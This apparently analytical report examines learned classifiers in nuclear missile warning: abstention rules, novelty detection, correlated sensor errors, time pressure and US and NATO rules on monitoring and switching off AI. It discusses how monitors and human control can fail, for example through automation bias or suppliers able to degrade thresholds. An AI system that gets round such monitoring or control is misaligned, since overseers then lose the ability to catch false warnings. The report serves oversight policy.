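Suppose the three-class warning classifier labels a burning gas pipeline as a launch with 97% confidence. Under Chow's rule, with a penalty of 5 for abstaining and 100 for a wrong answer, the expected penalty for answering is 3, so the classifier answers. But none of its labels is correct for a pipeline fire, so the actual penalty is 100.

Guarantees about selective risk, the error rate on the inputs a classifier chooses to answer, fail in the same way. Geifman and El-Yaniv use labelled examples to set a confidence threshold below which the classifier abstains, so that this error rate stays under a chosen target with 99.9% probability. On a standard set of small images, their network was 93.5% accurate when it answered every time. With a target of 1%, it answered on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee assumes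 that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so it does not cover the pipeline fire.

Wrong probabilities can be a problem even without novel events. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when probability estimates contain significant errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help if a classifier is regularly overconfident about launches, but not if its confidence on a new kind of event is meaningless.

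Engineers often correct overconfidence by recalibrating, for example by lowering every reported 97% to 93%. Fewer answers then clear a 95% threshold, but their ranking by confidence stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a classifier with 90% accuracy could, with perfect ranking, answer only the inputs it gets right and make no errors. Real classifiers fall short because they rank some wrong answers above right ones, and a correction that preserves the ranking cannot fix that. In the paper's tests, the most common recalibration method made confidence figures more accurate but barely improved the choice of which answers to withhold. Averaging five networks improved that choice the most.

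Rabanser and Papernot also tested classifiers on artificially damaged photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the data shifted further, the results fell further below those of perfect ordering, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a worse failure on the same collection of tissue slides. With one of the methods compared, accuracy on the remaining slides fell as the system withheld more answers, so it must have been withholding a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

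*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a different approach, selective calibration, in which the system answers only where it expects its confidence to match its accuracy. A classifier could then answer with 60% confidence, provided it is right about 60% of the time on such inputs. This suits operators who can factor a 60% chance of being right into their decisions, but engineers still have to use data to learn which inputs get reliable confidence figures.

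### Combining two kinds of doubt

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the system cannot determine which known class is right, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier learns to separate its classes but not how common each kind of input is, so by itself it supports only ambiguity rejection.

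Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out the best way to combine the two. Let r(x) be the expected error if the input is familiar, and let g(x) be the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). The best score is a weighted sum,

s(x) = r(x) + β × g(x)

and the system should answer when s(x) is below a limit. The weight β depends on how harmful it is to accept an unfamiliar input and on the share of familiar inputs that must get an answer. The table uses invented values, with β at 0.02 and a limit of 0.10.

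| Input | Expected error r | Ratio g | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known missile in clear weather | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.04 | Answer |
| Known missile, unusual cloud, weak signal | 0.07 | 3 | 0.13 | Abstain |
| Strange heat source that gets a confident label | 0.01 | 20 | 0.41 | Abstain |

The two-threshold method of Li and colleagues would accept the input in the middle row. With separate limits of 0.10 on expected error and 5 on the ratio, the input would pass both checks despite being somewhat doubtful on each, whereas a rule that adds the two measures catches such cases. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also derives a combined rule, which reduces to Chow's rule when accepting unfamiliar inputs carries no penalty and to pure novelty rejection at the other extreme.

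But engineers do not know g(x). Franc and colleagues prove that no method using only familiar data can reliably get close to the best rule for every possible distribution. This extends earlier impossibility results for OOD detection. Their method also uses unlabelled recordings from the deployed system, which contain both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A live warning system could collect examples of fires, glare and new satellites this way, but not of a nuclear attack.

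Thresholds chosen for one kind of novelty also work poorly on another. Li and colleagues chose a pair of thresholds using one set of unfamiliar photographs, then tested them with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs. The pair's F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best possible pair for the digits. It was still slightly better than the score for a confidence threshold alone (24.4) or a novelty threshold alone (24.9).

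Abstaining is the sensible default when an input is flagged as novel. If the penalty is 5 for abstaining and 100 for a wrong answer, an answer is worth giving only if it has at least a 95% chance of being right, and staff would have no evidence that an answer on a flagged input meets that threshold.

### What infrared and radar each contribute

Dual phenomenology lets operators check a second kind of sensor when the classifier abstains. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust while its engines burn. Radars later detect echoes from the missile or its warheads, once they come into view. In the passages that Hayes quotes from the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command bases its measure of "warning coverage" on the ability to detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles with both kinds of sensor.

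Staff rate infrared and radar coverage separately on the green, yellow and red scale, but two green ratings can overstate how much of the threat area both systems cover. If each system covers 75% of the area, the overlap could be as small as 50% of it. Hayes quotes no passage that explains how staff combine the two ratings.

Two satellites can view the same plume from different angles, which Strategic Command calls "stereo" coverage. This helps to locate the missile in three dimensions and to identify it. It can also reveal some false reports, but both satellites still rely on heat.

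| Cause of a false report of attack | What a second satellite would add | What radar would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected from cloud | Often reveals the error, because glare depends on the viewing angle | No object in flight |
| Burning gas pipeline | Confirms that the heat is real | No object in flight |
| Research rocket | Confirms that the launch is real | A real object, whose track may show that it is harmless |
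| Test data added after the sensors | Nothing, unless staff can see the satellite's own data | Nothing, unless staff can see the radar's own data |

The lack of a radar track is good evidence against a launch only if a working radar has searched the right part of the sky when a missile would have been there. Soon after a distant launch, an ordinary missile would not yet be in view of the radars, so the lack of a track is almost no evidence.

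### How shared causes weaken the second channel

Suppose the infrared and radar channels each give a wrong result once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in a million. Now suppose that a share s of each channel's errors comes from causes that affect both. With an error rate e for each channel,

joint error rate = s × e + [(1 − s) × e]²

If s is 10%, the rate is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. The last column in the table assumes that the second channel also confirms 99.9% of the real attacks the first one reports.

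| Errors with a shared cause | Both channels wrong | At 1,000 cases a day | A confirmation multiplies the odds of attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000 days | About 1,000 |
| 1% | One in 91,000 | Once in 91 days | About 90 |
| 10% | One in 10,000 | Once in 10 days | About 10 |
| 50% | One in 2,000 | Once in 2 days | About 2 |

In the 10% row, shared causes account for 99% of the joint errors. Removing every independent error from both channels would hardly change the joint error rate, so engineers would do much better to work on separating the channels. They would also struggle to prove that the channels are independent. By the rule of three, showing a joint error rate below one in a million takes about three million independent cases without a joint error.

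Requiring both channels to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. If each channel independently misses one real attack in 1,000, at least one of them will miss about two in 1,000, and those attacks will go unconfirmed.

Learned software could introduce shared causes in several ways:

- The infrared and radar classifiers use the same model or the same training scenarios. If every simulated attack had at least 100 missiles, both might dismiss an attack with eight.
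- A single program combines all the data, and operators see only its conclusion. One error in that program can then override two correct sensors.
- Software lowers the radar's detection threshold wherever the satellites report a launch. A false infrared report then makes a false radar track more likely.

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the 1979 test data would probably have caused an error in a single program that combined the sensors' readings. He also imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation for a national leader. The leader would be a human "in the loop" but would have no other information to judge the recommendation by, and people often defer too much to computers.

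There is still a good argument for combining data, because a faint plume and a faint radar track might each be too weak to report but convincing together. Engineers could keep this benefit by running the combining program alongside the separate infrared and radar reports rather than in place of them. Lin recommends this kind of separation more generally, so that people can keep working competently if the AI fails.

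An unprecedented attack may differ from the training data of both a learned infrared classifier and a learned radar classifier, and their monitors could then withhold both answers at once. Using conventional tracking software for the radar channel would be safer, because it needs no examples of an attack and so would not abstain when the attack is new. It can still share a faulty communications link or a mistaken assumption with the infrared channel.

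### Threats and failures that leave one channel

A rule that always requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor works only if both can detect the threat. Hayes doubts that a warning system built around ballistic missiles can track and warn of cruise missiles and drones. A cruise missile has no large rocket plume after launch and may fly too low for a distant radar to detect. Hypersonic glide vehicles have a bright launch, but radars detect them late. For such threats, commanders need to decide in advance what other evidence could count as confirmation, or a real attack may stay unconfirmed until it arrives.

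American satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. These provide a third kind of evidence and could confirm an attack even after the radars had been destroyed. But they can't confirm it until a warhead has exploded, which is too late for a leader who wants to decide before any warheads land.

An attacker may also destroy or jam one channel. Under the 2011 instruction, if both main sites that process strategic warning fail completely, staff are to follow predefined rules for releasing and classifying reports, and pass them on by voice. Hayes notes that the details are secret and that outsiders don't know how well this would work.

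If the relevant radar has been down for ten minutes, its lack of detections is not evidence against an attack. The outage might be part of an attack or the result of a power failure. A general coverage rating would not show whether the missile's reported path was covered, because the system could still be rated green with 75% of the threat area covered while the path lay in the other 25%.

### What operators should see

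An abstention means only that the classifier has no reliable answer, but a busy operator could easily read more into it. The operator may conclude that there is no attack if the launch warning disappears from the screen, or that there is one if a red "UNKNOWN" appears during a crisis. Officers who have seen thousands of harmless flags will probably dismiss the next one. In theatre warning, however, under the 2011 instruction, the Missile Warning Center gives users a "worst case" scenario, and staff who applied that practice to an abstention would report an attack. This may be reasonable when it leads troops to take shelter, but it would be dangerous in strategic warning.

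The theatre system already has a useful convention for recording a missing answer without treating it as a yes or a no. When staff poll the participants in a voice conference and one does not respond, they say "Nothing Heard" and move on. The system's outage reports, which give a cause and an expected time of return, are another good model.

A display could apply the same idea to each channel. When the classifier abstains, the display should keep the sensor's detection on the screen, give the reason for abstaining, and show when more evidence could arrive. The operator needs the reason because ambiguity and novelty call for different responses. An ambiguous input leaves a short list of possibilities, but that list may be wrong if the input is novel. The times and wording below are invented.

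| Situation | Misleading display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| The input is unfamiliar | Blank, or "No threat" | "Heat source detected 14:02. Not classified: unlike tested data" |
| The input fits two classes | "Launch 52%" | "Heat source detected 14:02. Not classified: launch or aircraft" |
| The radar searched and found nothing | "No track" | "Searched expected path 14:10–14:13. No object" |
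| The object would not yet be in view | "No track" | "Not yet in view. Earliest detection 14:10" |
| The radar is out of action | "No track" | "Radar unavailable since 13:50. Cause unknown" |
| Both reports depend on one program | "Confirmed by two sources" | "Infrared and radar agree. Both reports use the same classifier" |

Three of the radar situations produce the same "No track" on the misleading display, although only one of them is evidence against an attack.

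Commanders would have to test the notice's wording on crews, since a phrase that is clear to an engineer may alarm or reassure an operator. They could also run exercises in which crews with and without novelty flags estimate the chance of an attack. If faults and real attacks are equally likely to trigger the flag, the two groups' estimates should be similar. A wide difference would mean that the crews with flags are treating the classifier's abstention as evidence for or against an attack.

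## Abstaining when only minutes are left

When a warning classifier abstains, an operator has to judge the event from other evidence, which takes time. The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, meaning a president can order retaliation before enemy warheads land. Any minutes staff spend judging the event leave the president less time to make that decision.

### From launch to impact

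The table's second column comes from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), in which Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, gives a minute-by-minute schedule for a Russian intercontinental missile. In another article, the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair writes that a missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 15 minutes. The third column combines that flight time with his staff times for the Russian missile, so most of it is an estimate.

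| Step | Minutes after launch: missile from Russia | Minutes after launch: missile from a nearby submarine | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the plume | 1 | About 1 | Thick cloud could delay it |
| Classifier answers or abstains | 1–4 | 1–4 | Hypothetical, since no public source places a learned classifier here |
| Staff report their first level of confidence | 4 | 4 | Staff might work faster or slower in a real attack |
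| Staff reach the president and finish the first briefing | 4–10 | 4–10 | Depends on where the president and advisers are |
| Radar detects the missile | 10–15 | Unknown | Depends on the launch point |
| President decides | By 17 | By about 10 | Assumes five minutes from the decision to the first launch |
| First American missiles leave their silos | 22 | 15 | The full salvo takes another five minutes |
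| Impact | 27–30 | 15 | Depends on the range and the path |

Blair's figures are one expert's reconstruction, but other estimates are similar. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, also allow at least five minutes for the launch sequence. *Defense Primer*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, and War on the Rocks' *A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge* both put the president's decision time at less than ten minutes, compared with about seven in Blair's schedule. These writers may have relied on the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

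Radar detection time varies most. According to the NZ Herald, Blair expects two radars in Alaska to detect a North Korean missile within a few minutes, much sooner than a Russian one.

In the submarine case, the president would have to decide just as the briefing ended. Postol (2022) estimates that Russian radars would give Russian leaders seven or eight minutes' warning of an American submarine missile, a third to a quarter of what American leaders would have.

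Blair's schedule also puts the first briefing before radar confirmation, or at best at the same time. That seems to conflict with Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They write that a signal must appear on two kinds of sensor before staff assess it as a viable threat. Both accounts can be right if the president hears of a possible attack before staff have confirmed it. The first briefing would then rest mainly on infrared data, and a classifier that reads those data could strongly influence it.

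### What a withheld answer costs

The time an abstention takes depends on what staff do next. The first two checks below have invented durations, and both start two minutes after a Russian launch.

| Response to the abstention | First report to leaders | Time left for the president to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Operators read the infrared data themselves, in two minutes | Minute 4, on schedule | 7 minutes |
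| Operators also compare a second satellite, in four minutes | Minute 6 | 5 minutes |
| Staff wait for radar before they report | Minutes 10–15 | 1 minute at most |

The last row follows from Blair's figures. He allows six minutes from the first report to the end of the briefing. If the first report came at minute 10, the briefing would end at minute 16. If it came at minute 15, the briefing would end at minute 21, four minutes after the deadline for a decision.

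Staff could avoid most of this delay by gathering the president's advisers while they check. This would mean more conferences about harmless events, though officers can end a conference as soon as they find an error. Staff would also need a way to report an abstention, which fits none of the three levels Blair lists for the first report: no confidence, medium and high. Entering it as "no confidence" might stop the process during a real attack, and entering it as "medium" would report evidence that staff did not have. A fourth level, "not yet assessed", would be more accurate.

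### A confidence bar that falls with the clock

Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − A/E, where A is the penalty for abstaining and E the penalty for an error. If A rises as time runs out, the required confidence falls. Suppose E stays at 100 while A rises steadily from 5 at minute 2 to 40 at minute 12, and the classifier gives an event a 70% chance of being a launch throughout. It abstains until just after minute 9, when the required confidence falls to 70%, and then reports a launch.

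| Minute | Cost of abstaining | Bar | Result at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.95 | Abstains |
| 7 | 22.5 | 0.775 | Abstains |
| 12 | 40 | 0.60 | Reports a launch |

The evidence has not changed in those ten minutes, but an operator who sees "not classified" switch to "launch" at minute 12 will assume that new data have come in. The lower threshold also allows reassuring answers. If the classifier gives another event a 60% chance of being an aircraft and a 40% chance of being a launch, it will report an aircraft at minute 12.

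The calculation is correct if only A changes, but E probably rises too. An early false report does less harm on average because later checks may catch it. Suppose that an uncorrected false report costs 1,000. At minute 2, later checks would catch 90% of false reports, so the expected cost of one is 100. At minute 12 they would catch only 20%, and the expected cost is 800. The bar is then

1 − 40/800 = 0.95

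which is exactly where it started. With other numbers it could rise or fall. A designer who lets the bar fall because time is short is therefore assuming that the cost of delay grows faster than the cost of an error that nobody has time to correct.

That is a good reason to set the bar in advance, when people have time to debate both harms and test how often the classifier errs at each setting. With a fixed bar, a launch report also means the same thing at minute 12 as at minute 2, at least for inputs like those in the tests. If the software instead lowered its bar whenever it lost contact with a radar, an attacker could jam the radar and then send false signals that would not have passed before.

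With a fixed bar, the classifier may withhold a correct answer when operators have little other evidence. This matters less if the display still shows the detection itself. In theatre warning, where a false report may only send troops to shelter, E stays low and a falling bar is easier to defend. Designers could still set the whole schedule of bars beforehand and tell operators when an answer has appeared only because the bar was lowered as time ran out.

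### Two-action release

Theatre warning already requires an operator to take a second action to release a missile report in peacetime, which can be as simple as pressing the release button again. Under the passages that Hayes quotes, a site commander can drop this check in a crisis or war, with no further condition.

Hayes distinguishes this from the two-person rule. Here one operator acts twice, so the second action guards against a slip of the hand. It does little against a mistaken judgement, because an operator who wrongly believes a missile is in flight will press the button both times.

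In a hypothetical example, an operator handles 300 missile reports on a day of heavy fighting, and the second press adds two seconds to each. Dropping it would save ten minutes over the day. If one report in 1,000 would go out by accident without the second press, and the press stops nine in ten of those, accidental releases would rise from about one a month to one every three or four days. Theatre commanders might reasonably accept that trade, since missiles arrive quickly and staff can cancel a false report.

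The case for relaxing a novelty check in the same way is much weaker. The check tests whether the evidence is unfamiliar, which is more likely in a crisis. A false strategic report may also be impossible to cancel in time. The theatre rule is more useful as a model for deciding, before any crisis, who may relax the check.

### Reliance on automated advice under time pressure

Laboratory experiments suggest that hurried people rely more on automated advice. In *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure*, Rice and Keller (2009) asked people to look for tanks in aerial photographs with an automated aid. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was reliable.

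Whether advice comes before or after a person's own inspection may also matter. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey had participants search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, working alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. The shorter time made results worse with or without an aid when the advice came first, but harmed only those working alone when it came afterwards. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

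That last result supports trusting a good aid, but only on inputs it handles well. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how inaccurate aids affect pilots. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that showed commands for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The groups were small, and the experiment did not compare hurried pilots with unhurried ones.

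None of these tasks is much like missile warning, where operators have minutes instead of seconds and far more is at stake, but the results support a modest change to the display. If the classifier needs ten seconds and the first report is due three minutes after detection, the software could withhold the classifier's answer until the operator has looked at the infrared data and recorded a first opinion. In an unfamiliar event, a description such as "one heat source, rising" would probably also be safer than "report launch".

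### Launch on warning and the price of waiting

Abstaining is a serious problem only because someone may want to launch missiles before the attack lands. That option dates back to the first warning radars, which gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. People have long disagreed about whether the United States should keep it, and each side's position implies a different judgment of how serious an abstention is.

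Supporters of prompt launch point out that submarines can hide and bombers can take off, but a missile in a silo must leave before the warheads arrive or risk destruction. Chambers and colleagues argue that the ability to launch in time makes a Russian planner less confident of destroying those missiles and of forcing Washington to back down afterwards. They consider it a serious miscalculation for a president either to strike on a false warning or to fail to order a useful strike in time. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Richard Garwin, a presidential science adviser, also thought that launching on warning could strengthen deterrence. On this view, a classifier that gave no classification until radar confirmed the attack could remove the option of prompt launch without any president having decided to give it up. An enemy who knew the classifier abstained in unfamiliar cases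 would also have a reason to plan an attack it wouldn't recognise.

This is a serious argument, but Chambers and colleagues themselves limit its scope. They see great pressure to launch within minutes only in a massive strike that seems likely to succeed, and they call such a strike extremely unlikely. They add that American policy has been not to rely on launching on warning. They also consider a massive launch on a false warning extremely improbable, partly because staff identified every past false alarm before it reached a presidential decision.

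Critics think the warning is too unreliable for such a fast decision. Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked launch on warning in the Washington Post. In 2007 an American ambassador told a United Nations committee that US forces gave the president "maximum decision time and flexibility", a claim that Blair (2007) called patently wrong. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed an alternative he calls "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). A president who was unsure of a warning could order a retaliation that would begin a few hours later, with submarine missiles, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president.

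Falcone and colleagues extend this proposal to machine learning. Like Paul Scharre, they worry that a good peacetime record would lead people to trust such software too much. They add that software trained too heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one. Under their policy, staff could report a warning and then keep checking it. A in Chow's rule would stay low, and the classifier could keep its 0.95 threshold until radar or the lack of any explosion showed whether the warning was correct.

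The proposal has two weaknesses. First, one attacker could cause more than one of the events that would have to coincide for it to go wrong. Winnefeld thinks these are a false warning and a presidential order, together with the loss of the command system or of the president, and he considers the odds minuscule. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that someone might fake a signal across several systems and then cut communications, though they expect other links to survive because no real attack would have damaged them. Second, Winnefeld would still let a president who is certain launch immediately. A delay helps a leader who has doubts, but a classifier that reports a false attack with 99% confidence may remove those doubts. His policy therefore needs software that abstains on unfamiliar inputs, which in turn requires a policy that allows time to wait.

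The disagreement is partly about whether silo missiles would survive a large Russian attack. *A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge* holds that they cannot unless they are launched before it lands. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds probably survive. If the simulations are right, waiting would sacrifice far fewer missiles than supporters of prompt launch fear. Ford, in *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, tries to make waiting safer without banning prompt launch. He recommends missile defences and command systems that can survive an attack, so that leaders could credibly wait it out.

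Others hope to gain the time with faster machines. The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* describes FORGE, an Air Force programme to collect missile-warning data and pass it quickly to decision-makers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin accepts that AI could resolve conflicting signals sooner, but warns that it might also produce more false signs of attack. Chambers and colleagues doubt the gain would be large. The missile's flight time sets the limit, so in a large attack even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes". They suggest that the United States could prioritise reducing false alarms over getting slightly earlier warning.

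An extra minute or two can still help the operator a lot. Suppose that processing now takes two of the three minutes between detection and the first report, and that new software cuts this to ten seconds. The operator's time to check the result rises from one minute to almost three, enough for the two-minute check after an abstention. Commanders would have to reserve that time for checking, since they could instead demand the report two minutes earlier. The operator would also need data to check the result against. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional sergeant at Buckley who has less than two minutes to assess a warning in 2028. With his new machine-learning tools, he can no longer see the raw sensor data he used to consult, so more time alone would not help him much.

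## What the rules require and who may take a classifier off duty

A monitor can withhold a doubtful answer automatically, but people have to decide whether the classifier stays in use. American policy only partly specifies who decides and on what grounds. The closest thing to a general rule is the "governable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020.

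### The "governable" principle, clause by clause

The principle is a single sentence with four working parts:

- *"Fulfill their intended functions."* The department must design AI for a purpose, so someone has to state what a classifier is for. A statement such as "report rocket launches viewed from at least ten degrees above the horizon" would lead naturally to a check on operating conditions, but the principle doesn't mention one.
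- *"Detect and avoid unintended consequences."* This comes closest to a duty to monitor. It leaves open whether software or a person does the detecting, and when. A false report of attack is a consequence, while an unfamiliar input is only a possible cause of one. An operator who compared every report with radar data could arguably satisfy this clause without an OOD detector.
- *"Disengage or deactivate deployed systems."* There must be a way to switch the system off. The clause does not name who may use it or oblige anyone to do so.
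- *"Demonstrate unintended behavior."* The power to switch off applies to systems that have visibly gone wrong. A classifier that labels a pipeline fire a launch with 97% confidence shows nothing unusual until somebody learns about the fire.

The principle therefore requires certain abilities, but not runtime self-monitoring. The drafting history supports this reading. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, proposed "human or automated" disengagement of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department dropped both phrases, which removed the only mention of a system that might disengage itself.

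A lawyer could still argue that the principle requires more in strategic warning. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile or avoid a consequence that has already happened, so detection has to come before leaders act on the report. That reading is sensible, but either a novelty detector or a second kind of sensor would help to meet the requirement, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

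### Weapons, allies and aircraft

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, is more concrete. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from its operator. This is a form of abstention, and it works only if something detects that the weapon can no longer meet those limits. Operators must also have clear feedback on the system's status and a clear way to switch functions on and off. If a modified system falls outside what officials approved, it needs senior approval again. But the directive does not require anyone to compare live inputs with the training data.

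The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it applies to a targeting classifier inside a weapon but not to a warning classifier. If a person selects the targets, the weapon counts as "semi-autonomous" and generally needs no senior review. It is less clear whether the directive covers separate software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire involving systems that recommend targets. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan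 to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how officials apply the present text.

NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI nearly copy the American wording, but they commit members to being able to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation". This also allows smaller measures, such as restricting a classifier to one region, which are a better response to a novelty flag than switching the classifier off.

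The European Union's aviation safety agency is much more specific. Under its 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers should build systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the stated operating conditions, in both range and distribution. The distribution matters because an image's brightness and angle can each be within the permitted range even if the combination rarely occurs in the training data. Developers should also monitor the outputs and record the results. Dario and colleagues cite the agency as one of several safety authorities that stress the practical need for OOD monitoring. The agency's guidance is for civil aircraft, so missile-warning centres don't have to follow it, but it shows that a regulator can write such a requirement in a few lines.

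| Text | What someone must be able to detect | Response | Does it cover a warning classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "governable" principle (2020) | Unintended consequences | Disengage or deactivate | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An attack that would exceed the commander's limits | Stop, or get more input from the operator | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | Unintended consequences | Steps such as disengagement | Yes, as a political commitment |
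| European aviation guidance (2024) | Inputs outside the stated range or distribution | Record the result, among other measures | No |

### Which American texts still apply

The 2020 principles appear to remain in effect, though with less support from senior leaders. SOFREP, a military news site, reports in *DOD on Killer AI Robots* that the 2023 directive incorporated them, which makes them part of formal weapons policy. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued a new AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage that Defense One (2026) quotes from that section rejects models with ideological "tuning" and does not mention the ability to switch a system off. In March 2026 the Department of the Air Force's website still listed the older strategy for carrying out the principles, but this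 is weak evidence because web pages often stay up after the policies they describe have ended.

The larger change came on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so there may be rules on warning systems that the public can't read.

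The memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which means that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. This is a firmer basis for a monitor than the governable principle, because it covers how a system is operating as well as the harm it does, though it does not mention inputs. AI must also be "robust", which the memorandum defines to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. Engineers can hardly show that a classifier meets that standard unless they know when it has left those conditions, so a check on operating conditions would be useful evidence. Standard methods for testing AI were due within 120 days, by 3 October, and White House officials were to review them before any publication. A rule on unfamiliar inputs would fit naturally in those methods.

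The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A supplier that could change a detector's threshold remotely could degrade a warning classifier without changing the classifier itself. Government staff would therefore have to control the threshold, and the supplier could only recommend suspending the classifier.

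### What "human control" leaves open

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no definitions and no means of verification.

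Both commitments are about the decision and its execution. Human control and monitoring are separate requirements, and a system can meet either without the other. Suppose an unmonitored classifier wrongly reports an attack with 99% confidence, staff brief the president, and the president orders a launch that crews carry out by hand. Humans would have taken every step that the commitments cover. Software that launched missiles automatically whenever a classifier with an excellent monitor reported an attack would violate both commitments.

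American policy briefly came closer to covering attack warning. Guidance issued in 2024 under Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions "critical to informing" a president's nuclear decision or to executing it, and warning of an attack plainly informs that decision. But agencies could have complied by seating an officer beside a classifier, even if the officer had no way to know that an input was unfamiliar. Trump's June memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance.

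Officers sometimes describe the human as a check on the data too. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command argues that AI is only as good as the data it receives, and that a human must stay in the loop because corrupted data may go unnoticed. He is right that it may go unnoticed, but a person who receives only a label and a percentage can't detect it either.

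### Proposals for reviews and frameworks

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how a country could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The article questions three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that staff can test a technology adequately. It also doubts that human control means much when leaders rely on AI assessments. A reviewer of a warning classifier could ask for a list of every learned component that affects the first report to the president, and for a demonstration of what happens when a component's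 input is unlike anything in its tests.

The Federation of American Scientists is more specific about who should do the work. It proposes that five bodies, including Strategic Command and DARPA, write a framework for assessing AI risks in nuclear command and in the care of the weapons, which Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply. Its memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would also be a good way to test novelty flags. But the first risk it lists is "confabulation", the confident falsehoods that chatbots and similar systems produce. A classifier with three labels instead fails by forcing an unfamiliar event into one of them, and the framework would need to name that failure separately. The memo also states that simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors, but it gives no example,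 so it adds little to the limited public evidence.

*AI and Nuclear Command: Making Human Control Operational* (Arms Control Today, 2026) calls for agreements between states that turn the general principle of human control into practical safeguards.

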